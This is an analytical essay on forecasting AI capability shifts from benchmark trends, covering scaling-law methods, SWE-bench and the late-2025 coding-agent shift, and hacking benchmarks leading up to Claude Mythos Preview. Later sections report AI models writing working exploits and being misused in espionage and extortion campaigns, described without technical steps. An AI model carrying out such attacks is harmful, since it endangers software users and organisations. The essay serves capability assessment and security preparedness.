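When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope is how fast scores rise around that point, and it depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A computer adjusts all the values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

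On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, their predicted scores are 6%, 23% and 61%. The frontier had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so a model one year ahead of GPT-5 would score 89%. (The published index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.)

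The estimates are least reliable for the tests a forecaster cares about most. If a model with a capability of 2.0 scores 2% on a new benchmark, a slope of 3 puts the difficulty at 3.3 and a slope of 6 puts it at 2.65. At the usual rate of progress, models would reach a score of 50% more than a year later under the first estimate than under the second, and other scores close to zero are little help in choosing between them. Ho and colleagues think that their model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make it predict rising scores too late.

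The model fits older data well. Its average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Its predictions are less accurate where developers specialize. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

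Ho and colleagues also checked whether capability predicts METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on a random sample of roughly 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average horizon. For GPT-5, the fitted formula gives about three hours, not far from METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. But a random split is an easier test than a forecast, because the models used to fit the line usually include some from both before and after the one being predicted.

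Using the index itself for a *backtest* creates a similar problem. A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data, using only what was known before the date being predicted. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so an old model's value can change even if nobody has tested that model again. An analyst who uses today's values for 2023 models is therefore using information from later years.

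### Why the scores rise together

All of these methods rely on benchmarks agreeing with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports high rank correlations both within and across categories, with a median of 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks. Part of this agreement comes from comparing models that are years apart. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2, the newest and oldest models in the METR data that Epoch AI used. The paper also gives the example of METR's time horizons and the mathematics test FrontierMath, which correlate highly over the full period even though current models differ on them. The correlation among models of the same generation is more relevant to a forecaster, and it is probably lower.

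Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for the agreement between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers do that work.

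Benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether one ability is behind all of them or developers improve each skill separately. In the first case, an easy test should predict a hard test of a new kind. In the second, the prediction holds only for skills that developers are working on, and it could fail without warning if their priorities changed.

The evidence so far is thin. In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component explained about half of the variation, and the second was borderline significant. Models that score high on the second are good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Since Anthropic had focused on coding agents, this is slight evidence for the contingent view. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is probably stronger evidence, but that spending could also be improving general ability.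 Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that their developers did not train for, though outsiders rarely know what was in the training data.

Researchers disagree on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little. The first, general component explained nearly 80% of the variance in the data of Ruan and colleagues, whose models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters, but only about half in Epoch AI's data, which used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards. A wider range of models probably makes this component look larger.

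### Forecasts for early 2026

To give advance warning, a forecaster also has to predict the inputs. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing so. Two predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training computation. The other four used the date or computation to predict a general measure of ability, then converted that into a score with a logistic curve. The general measure was either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

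They backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups and, starting with the second group, predicted each group's results by fitting each method on all the earlier groups. The errors below are for frontier models only, and an error of 0.10 is about ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from computation |
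|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through first principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date predicted scores on the harder test best when it was first used to estimate a general measure of capability, which was then used to predict the score. The date is a proxy for both growing computation and better methods. Some of the test periods were only two months long, though, and each contained few frontier models. The table is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead, which Pimpale and colleagues went on to make in February 2025.

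"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted scores on three benchmarks for agents: SWE-bench Verified, the hacking exercises of Cybench, and the machine learning research engineering tasks of RE-Bench. The forecasts used Elo ratings because nearly every frontier model had one. There were separate forecasts for low and high *elicitation*, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning used to bring out what a model can do. The low forecast assumed the researchers' own simple set-up, with three tools and at most 50 messages, and the high forecast used the best publicly reported results. Better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 33% in the simple set-up to 62.2% in the best public one.

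| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | Best score at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 100% (February 2026) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None made | No comparable score appears to be public |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was good. It overshot by six points, or about three or four months of progress at the rate it implied. Assuming that the score would stay at 62.2% would have produced an error of nearly 19 points. The low forecast is harder to judge because a fair comparison would require running the newer models in the same simple set-up with the same limits.

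The high forecast for Cybench was 34 points too low, and the error in timing was worse than that suggests. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, but a model scored 100% in February 2026, two months before the interval began. Such scores depend on how many attempts a model gets at each exercise, which the forecast did not fix, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

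Both forecasts used the same trend in Elo ratings, but one came out too high and the other too low. An error in the trend would have pushed both in the same direction, so at least part of the error must lie in the second step, from rating to benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that researchers had put far less effort into improving results on Cybench than on SWE-bench, so Cybench's past scores understated what models could do. On SWE-bench Verified, they assumed that a perfect score was possible. If faulty tasks put the real maximum lower, the curve would overshoot near the top.

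On RE-Bench, models were forecast to match the expert baseline, a score of 1, around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so hardly any outcome could have contradicted the forecast. It was based on METR's scores for only eight models.

Two benchmarks are too few to establish a track record, but the larger miss, on Cybench, matters because the forecast was too slow. Someone who had used that forecast to decide when to prepare for AI hacking would have thought they still had most of 2026 to do so.

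### Where the relations break

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all of their data came from models that had improved mainly through more training on text. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of its *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The old data could not show how much this would help. Ho and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method. A straight line fitted to capabilities up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier that year was a reasoning model. Because Ho and colleagues had deliberately picked the least favourable starting date, the small error is fairly reassuring about the general trend.

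Scores on individual tests can depart from the trend by much more. Reasoning helps more with some tasks than with others, so a new training method can change the relation between two benchmarks even while both scores keep rising. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) argues that this relation can change among frontier models, whether each score moves smoothly or in jumps. If so, weights fitted on older models would gradually stop working, and a forecaster would find out only after the predictions had started to go wrong.

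Kearns (2025) raises a different objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *Construct validity* is a psychology term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and argues that the first principal component is mostly a stand-in for model size, so it should not be called a capability. He also objects that principal components treat every quirk of a test, such as an awkward answer format, as part of the ability being measured. His alternative lets size influence several capabilities and gives each test its own error term.

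He compared the two by leaving out one task at a time, fitting on the lower-scoring 80% of models and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error, measured in log-odds, was 1.156 for his model, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task about sequences of events. Without that task, the average would be 0.89 for his model and 0.99 for the observational scaling law.

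These results support only part of the critique. If the principal components contained only model size, they could not have predicted so much better than size did. Ruan and colleagues also meant them as a substitute for computation that works across model families, and prediction requires only a good substitute. Kearns's point is stronger when applied to the components' names. Calling a component "reasoning" suggests that it will predict any test that needs reasoning, and the large weight of language puzzles in the subtraction formula is a reason to doubt that.

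The scores on easier tests may also be unreliable. Ruan and colleagues did not account for test questions leaking into training data. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other companies do. If so, a law fitted on open models could misjudge closed ones, which are usually the first to reach a new capability.

Even a perfect version of the method would only predict a score. Lewis argues in *General capability* that the ECI measures a tendency to do well on benchmarks, which is related to real capability but may distort it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and leave out much economically useful work. Even if a forecaster had known in February 2025 what the best SWE-bench Verified score would be a year later, they would still have had to estimate how high the score must be before companies hand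 real programming work to agents in order to predict a capability shift. Ruan and colleagues could estimate the relation between easy and hard tests from dozens of models, but there are too few past shifts to estimate the relation between scores and shifts in the same way.

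## SWE-bench and the coding agents of late 2025

In November and December 2025, many programmers switched from asking AI systems for snippets of code to giving them whole tasks. They used *coding agents*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and tries again when something fails. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard benchmark for this kind of work, had been rising for more than a year. But Claude Opus 4.5, the model that many of these programmers credit with the change, scored 80.9%, only slightly above the 77.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

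### Dating the shift

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Over the next three months, several well-known programmers described a sudden change in coding agents. Simon Willison collected their accounts on his blog in *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*. The writer Paul Ford, who once ran a software consultancy, thought that Claude Code had become much better in November and could now work for an hour and deliver a whole website or app. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, put the change slightly later, saying coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, until then a skeptic, gave agents jobs that would have taken him months and found that the agents kept getting them right.

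Willison's label attracts people who noticed a jump, but his own first impression was different. On launch day, Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, described a weekend with a preview of the model, which did most of a large reorganization of one of his programs. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He couldn't say what a few more points on SWE-bench Verified meant for his daily work. Six weeks later he wrote that the new models had crossed an "invisible capability line".

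The traces that agents leave on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, suggest a more gradual change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of projects showed such traces by mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) puts the share at 22 to 29% by 21 February 2026, in a sample of 128,018 projects, and dates most of the adoption to between March and October 2025, before the supposed turning point. However, a project can show traces after trying an agent once, so these figures are weak evidence of how much work the agents were doing.

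Commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, are a better measure of that. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), agents' share of commits in the projects it tracked rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, and Claude Code accounted for half of the agents' commits. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) reported in early February that Claude Code made 4% of all public commits on GitHub. The first paper's data begin in December, so they can't show whether the growth began then or earlier. The two kinds of data are consistent if many programmers already had an agent by the autumn and gave it far more of their work over the winter.

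Adoption of coding agents has continued to grow. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found adoption more than twice as high among new projects as in their earlier sample. By November 2026, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found signs of an agent in 21% of 1,805 recent pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before merging.

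The lead times below run to 24 November 2025. Anyone who prefers Karpathy's December can add about a month.

### How SWE-bench sets and scores a task

Researchers built SWE-bench in October 2023 from problems that users had reported on GitHub in 12 Python projects. In each case a programmer had already fixed the problem and added tests to confirm the fix. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group, which already passed on the old code, checks whether the agent has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

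OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives examples of good and bad tasks. In a good one, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that the fixed function handles it correctly. In a bad one, the machine learning library scikit-learn ignores an option that users can set. The hidden test requires a warning with specific wording that the bug report never mentions, so an agent has almost no chance of passing.

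To remove tasks of the second kind, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. It discarded 68.3% and published 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

These 500 tasks are mostly small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They put only three at more than four hours. Nearly half of all the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

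### From 2% to 80.9%

| Date | Score | Test and system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | about 2% | Full SWE-bench, best model at launch |
| August 2024 | 20% | Full SWE-bench, best agent |
| August 2024 | 33.2% | Verified, GPT-4o in the best set-up OpenAI tried |
| February 2025 | 62.2% | Verified, best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | Verified, best model |
| 19 November 2025 | 77.9% | Verified, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
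| 24 November 2025 | 80.9% | Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 |

Part of the rise came from the change of test in August 2024. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark, and removing the bad tasks doubled its score without any change to the model.

Scores first moved between October 2023 and August 2024, 15 to 25 months before the shift. The score on SWE-bench Verified passed 50% between August 2024 and February 2025, 9 to 15 months before the shift. A straight line between the scores from those two months crosses 50% in late November 2024, almost exactly a year before the shift. Saturation came at about the same time as the shift. On 19 November 2025, the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored 76.2%, 77.2% and 77.9%, each with a standard error of about 1.9 points because the benchmark has 500 tasks.

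By the first two measures, SWE-bench was a usefully early indicator. The score was also fairly predictable, since the high forecast made in February 2025 missed by only about six points. But nobody could tell from the benchmark which score would matter. Brand and Denain came closest in June 2025, writing that saturation would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium problems in Python projects on their own. That was a reasonable prediction, though the jobs Ford and Woolf described were much larger.

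The score also didn't indicate that November would be special. Between August 2024 and November 2025, the log-odds of success on Verified rose by about 0.14 a month. At that rate, they should have risen by about 0.26 in the eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and they actually rose by 0.22.

### A small gain with a large effect

Opus 4.5 solved 18 or 19 more of the 500 tasks than Sonnet 4.5 did. Taken at face value, the scores don't show that this took agents past a reliability threshold. Such a threshold is one reading of Willison's "invisible capability line", and it could explain why the difference mattered so much. A programmer can leave an agent alone only if it rarely fails, and the chance of a failure grows with the length of the job. Suppose a project needs ten changes, each as hard as an average SWE-bench task, and the agent has to get all ten right. It would succeed 7.5%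 of the time at 77.2% per change, and 12% of the time at 80.9%. That is a large relative gain, but an agent that fails seven times in eight isn't one that "basically works".

Better tools around the model may also explain the improvement. *Claude Code Hits Different*, a very enthusiastic article in the newsletter Interconnects, calls it odd that the improvement seemed to arrive weeks after Claude Code had adopted Opus 4.5, and suggests that a small change to the product may have been responsible. That would also explain why Willison noticed nothing on the first weekend. Tools can have effects this large. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the software around it, and Brand and Denain note that a custom set-up raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%. But nobody seems to have identified the change to Claude Code, and the Interconnects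 article acknowledges that the gain may have been partly imagined.

*November Inflection* (2026) credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try it. The holiday probably explains why so many accounts date from January and February, but it can't explain much of the lasting change, because the agents' share of commits kept growing until at least March, after people had gone back to work.

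The benchmark may also have had too few long tasks to show how much the models had improved at them. Only 45 of the 500 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, so even a model that went from solving none of them to solving all of them would gain just nine points. METR's central estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was nearly five hours, longer than almost anything in the test.

### What maintainers would accept

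SWE-bench checks whether code works. Maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the code alone. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that pass the tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether good work was failing the tests, which happened on only one of 27 tasks. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

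The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how much reviewers disagree and divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would report 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and the gap was clear in all three projects. Without the adjustment, it was 35 points. Acceptance also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this was weak, and the difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their day.

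The set-up was in some ways unfair to the models. They got one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise the work after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Maintainers normally expect a change to come with its own tests, but METR told them to ignore that, which helped the models. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human fixes, and they worked without the automatic checks they usually rely on. The sample was also small, with four maintainers from three Python projects.

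The reasons for rejection may help explain the puzzle of Opus 4.5. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't measure. If Opus 4.5 continued that trend, its users would have had much less code to clean up while its score barely moved. METR's study ends with Sonnet 4.5, so this is a guess, but it seems to me a better explanation than the holidays.

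### Whether agents saved time

Two trials by METR measured AI's effect on programmers directly. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), covered 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one, with equal odds. Between February and June 2025, when AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

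The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects (over a million lines on average) and the unreliability of the models. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The team warned against applying the result to new or unfamiliar projects. But the best models then solved 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so the result showed that a model could earn a respectable score and still not benefit some skilled users.

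The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that with AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the trial and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most.

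METR considers these estimates too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR has dropped this study design. The study's averages cover the whole period, so they can't show whether the benefit arrived suddenly in November, but the refusals are themselves fairly good evidence of a shift.

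Measures of code volume suggest larger effects but are harder to trust. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree. In the 2025 trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines per expected hour of work but were still slower.

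### Flawed tests

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details missing from the task description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, the name used in the original fix, so a solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for changes the description didn't request, such as fixes to two other bugs.

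The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the original fix for a task, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by drawing on training data about a later version of the software. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that OpenAI may benefit from discrediting a test on which its rivals do well, but OpenAI published its examples, which include its own models.

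These findings make the reliability threshold much more plausible. The audit implies that about 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are faulty. The table below repeats the earlier calculation under different assumptions about the faulty tasks.

| Treatment of the 82 faulty tasks | Sonnet 4.5: one task | Opus 4.5: one task | Sonnet 4.5: ten in a row | Opus 4.5: ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as normal | 77% | 81% | 7.5% | 12% |
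| Remove them, assuming both models failed them all | 92% | 97% | 45% | 72% |
| Remove them, assuming both models solved 31 from memory | 85% | 89% | 20% | 32% |

In the second row, Opus 4.5 fails less than half as often as Sonnet 4.5, and a ten-step job goes from likely to fail to likely to succeed, which a programmer would notice. This is the most favorable case, and real projects don't consist of ten independent bug fixes. Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5 to 10% of tasks were faulty, which would make the effect smaller. But when scores are near a test's ceiling, a large drop in failures can produce only a small rise in the score.

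OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If all the broken tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, so models must be passing a good number of them. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks found this to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, nearly enough to account for the roughly 10 points above 70%.

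### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark in June 2026 that is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a coding agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*) worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task from their own projects. A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement that the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the remaining criteria, such as readability and style. Some checks are ordinary tests, and a language model grades others. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail.

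In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical, but a later change to the function would not affect those lines, so the solution gets zero. Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%.

Latent Space (2026), a newsletter whose staff contributed to FrontierCode, wrote that one tier of the benchmark shows, in hindsight, the acceleration of late 2025 that SWE-bench did not show. That would support the idea that the shift was in quality. But FrontierCode came out half a year after the acceleration, too late to serve as a warning, and its makers knew what they were hoping to find.

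The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more essential requirements. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions don't mention.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
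| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The harder version separates the models far better. The tasks are private, which protects them from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the earlier version already gave zero to any run where the agent looked up the solution online.

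FrontierCode probably predicts a different shift from the one in 2025. That year, programmers began to hand whole tasks to agents, even though maintainers would still have rejected many of the first attempts, because programmers could read the results and send them back. A high score on FrontierCode would suggest that programmers could start to skip that review.

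## Hacking tests and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from general release, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, as part of an effort to secure important software called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026).

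Hacking involves two skills. An attacker has to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, and then develop an *exploit*, a working attack that uses it. In March 2026, Anthropic still described Claude Opus 4.6, its model from February, as far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

Mythos Preview produced far more working exploits than Opus 4.6, but its gain was narrower than the raw counts suggest. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway on 29 more. According to the system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model, the test consisted of 250 attempts and left out part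 of the browser's defenses. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

The date of the shift is also debatable. The lead times below run to 7 April 2026, when outsiders learned what Mythos Preview could do. Carlini and colleagues had by then been testing the model for about a month, so the capability existed inside Anthropic by early March. Criminals and spies had started using weaker models even earlier. Peters cites two cases that Anthropic disclosed: an extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, reported in August 2025, and a state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets, reported in November. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign.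 Someone interested mainly in misuse might date the shift to 2025.

### Cybench reaches full marks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into practice systems to find a secret string called the flag. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, digital forensics and other areas. An agent gets a description, some files and often a practice server, and works by typing commands. It scores one point if it finds the flag and zero otherwise.

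The competitions also provided a measure of each task's difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When the benchmark launched in August 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues also divided the tasks into steps and gave partial credit. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the group, scored highest on that measure, with 46.8%, although it solved only 10% of the full tasks. The partial-credit result was a faint early signal at most, because there were only 40 tasks and one attempt at each, but the whole-task scores didn't show even that.

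| Date | Model | Score per attempt, as reported | After Anthropic corrected its grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 25% | |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | |

The 25% comes from a leaderboard that Princeton HAL maintained, and the later scores come from Anthropic, which ran 35 to 37 of the 40 tasks with its own tools. Better elicitation therefore probably explains part of the rise between early 2025 and September. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved every task at least once in 30 tries and declared the test saturated. In April, it found that its graders had marked some correct answers wrong, and the corrected score for Opus 4.6 was 100% on single attempts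 too.

Cybench scores moved before the shift by every measure. They were already above zero when the benchmark launched, more than 19 months before Mythos Preview, so nobody can date the first movement exactly. Frontier models passed 50% sometime between 6 and 13 months before the shift and saturated the benchmark two months before it. SWE-bench Verified, by comparison, saturated at about the same time as the shift in coding.

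Some people did act on signs like these. When Anthropic declared Cybench saturated, it wrote that it expected scores on other hacking tests to rise quickly. It also added safeguards against misuse, although its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" hacking capability, a classification that Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes as a precaution. In January, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) had reported a small experiment in which agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan advised people to prepare for attackers to be limited by how much AI they could run rather than by how many hackers they employed.

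After that, Cybench could no longer show improvement. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%, though Opus 4.6 almost never exploited the Firefox flaws and Mythos Preview did so most of the time. Someone relying only on Cybench would have concluded in April that nothing had changed. The perfect score in February also didn't show that the capability had arrived, because competition tasks are mostly small and self-contained, and a model that can solve all of them may still fail against a heavily defended browser.

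CyberGym left more room for improvement. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model gets a description of each one and has to trigger it. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. That is a good gain for two months, but it would have looked like ordinary progress, since triggering a flaw is only the first step towards exploiting it. The highest achievable score is also well below 100%. Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspects that other problems leave the test essentially saturated.

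### How long a hacking task models can finish

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to hacking. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, often before their release. Each test is a self-contained task in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks.

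In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026 its new internal estimate, based on models from late 2024 onward, was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were later well above both trends.

Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. From there, the slower trend would put the horizon at about 27 minutes in April 2026, and the faster one at about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This is hard to reconcile with either trend, although success on six tasks does not establish a horizon and the tasks may happen to suit AI. AISI does not know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

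The results for these models are close to the limit of what the suite can measure. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with up to 100 million in its longer exercises, where scores were still rising at that limit. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The longest task is only 12 hours, so the suite can't show where either model would begin to fail.

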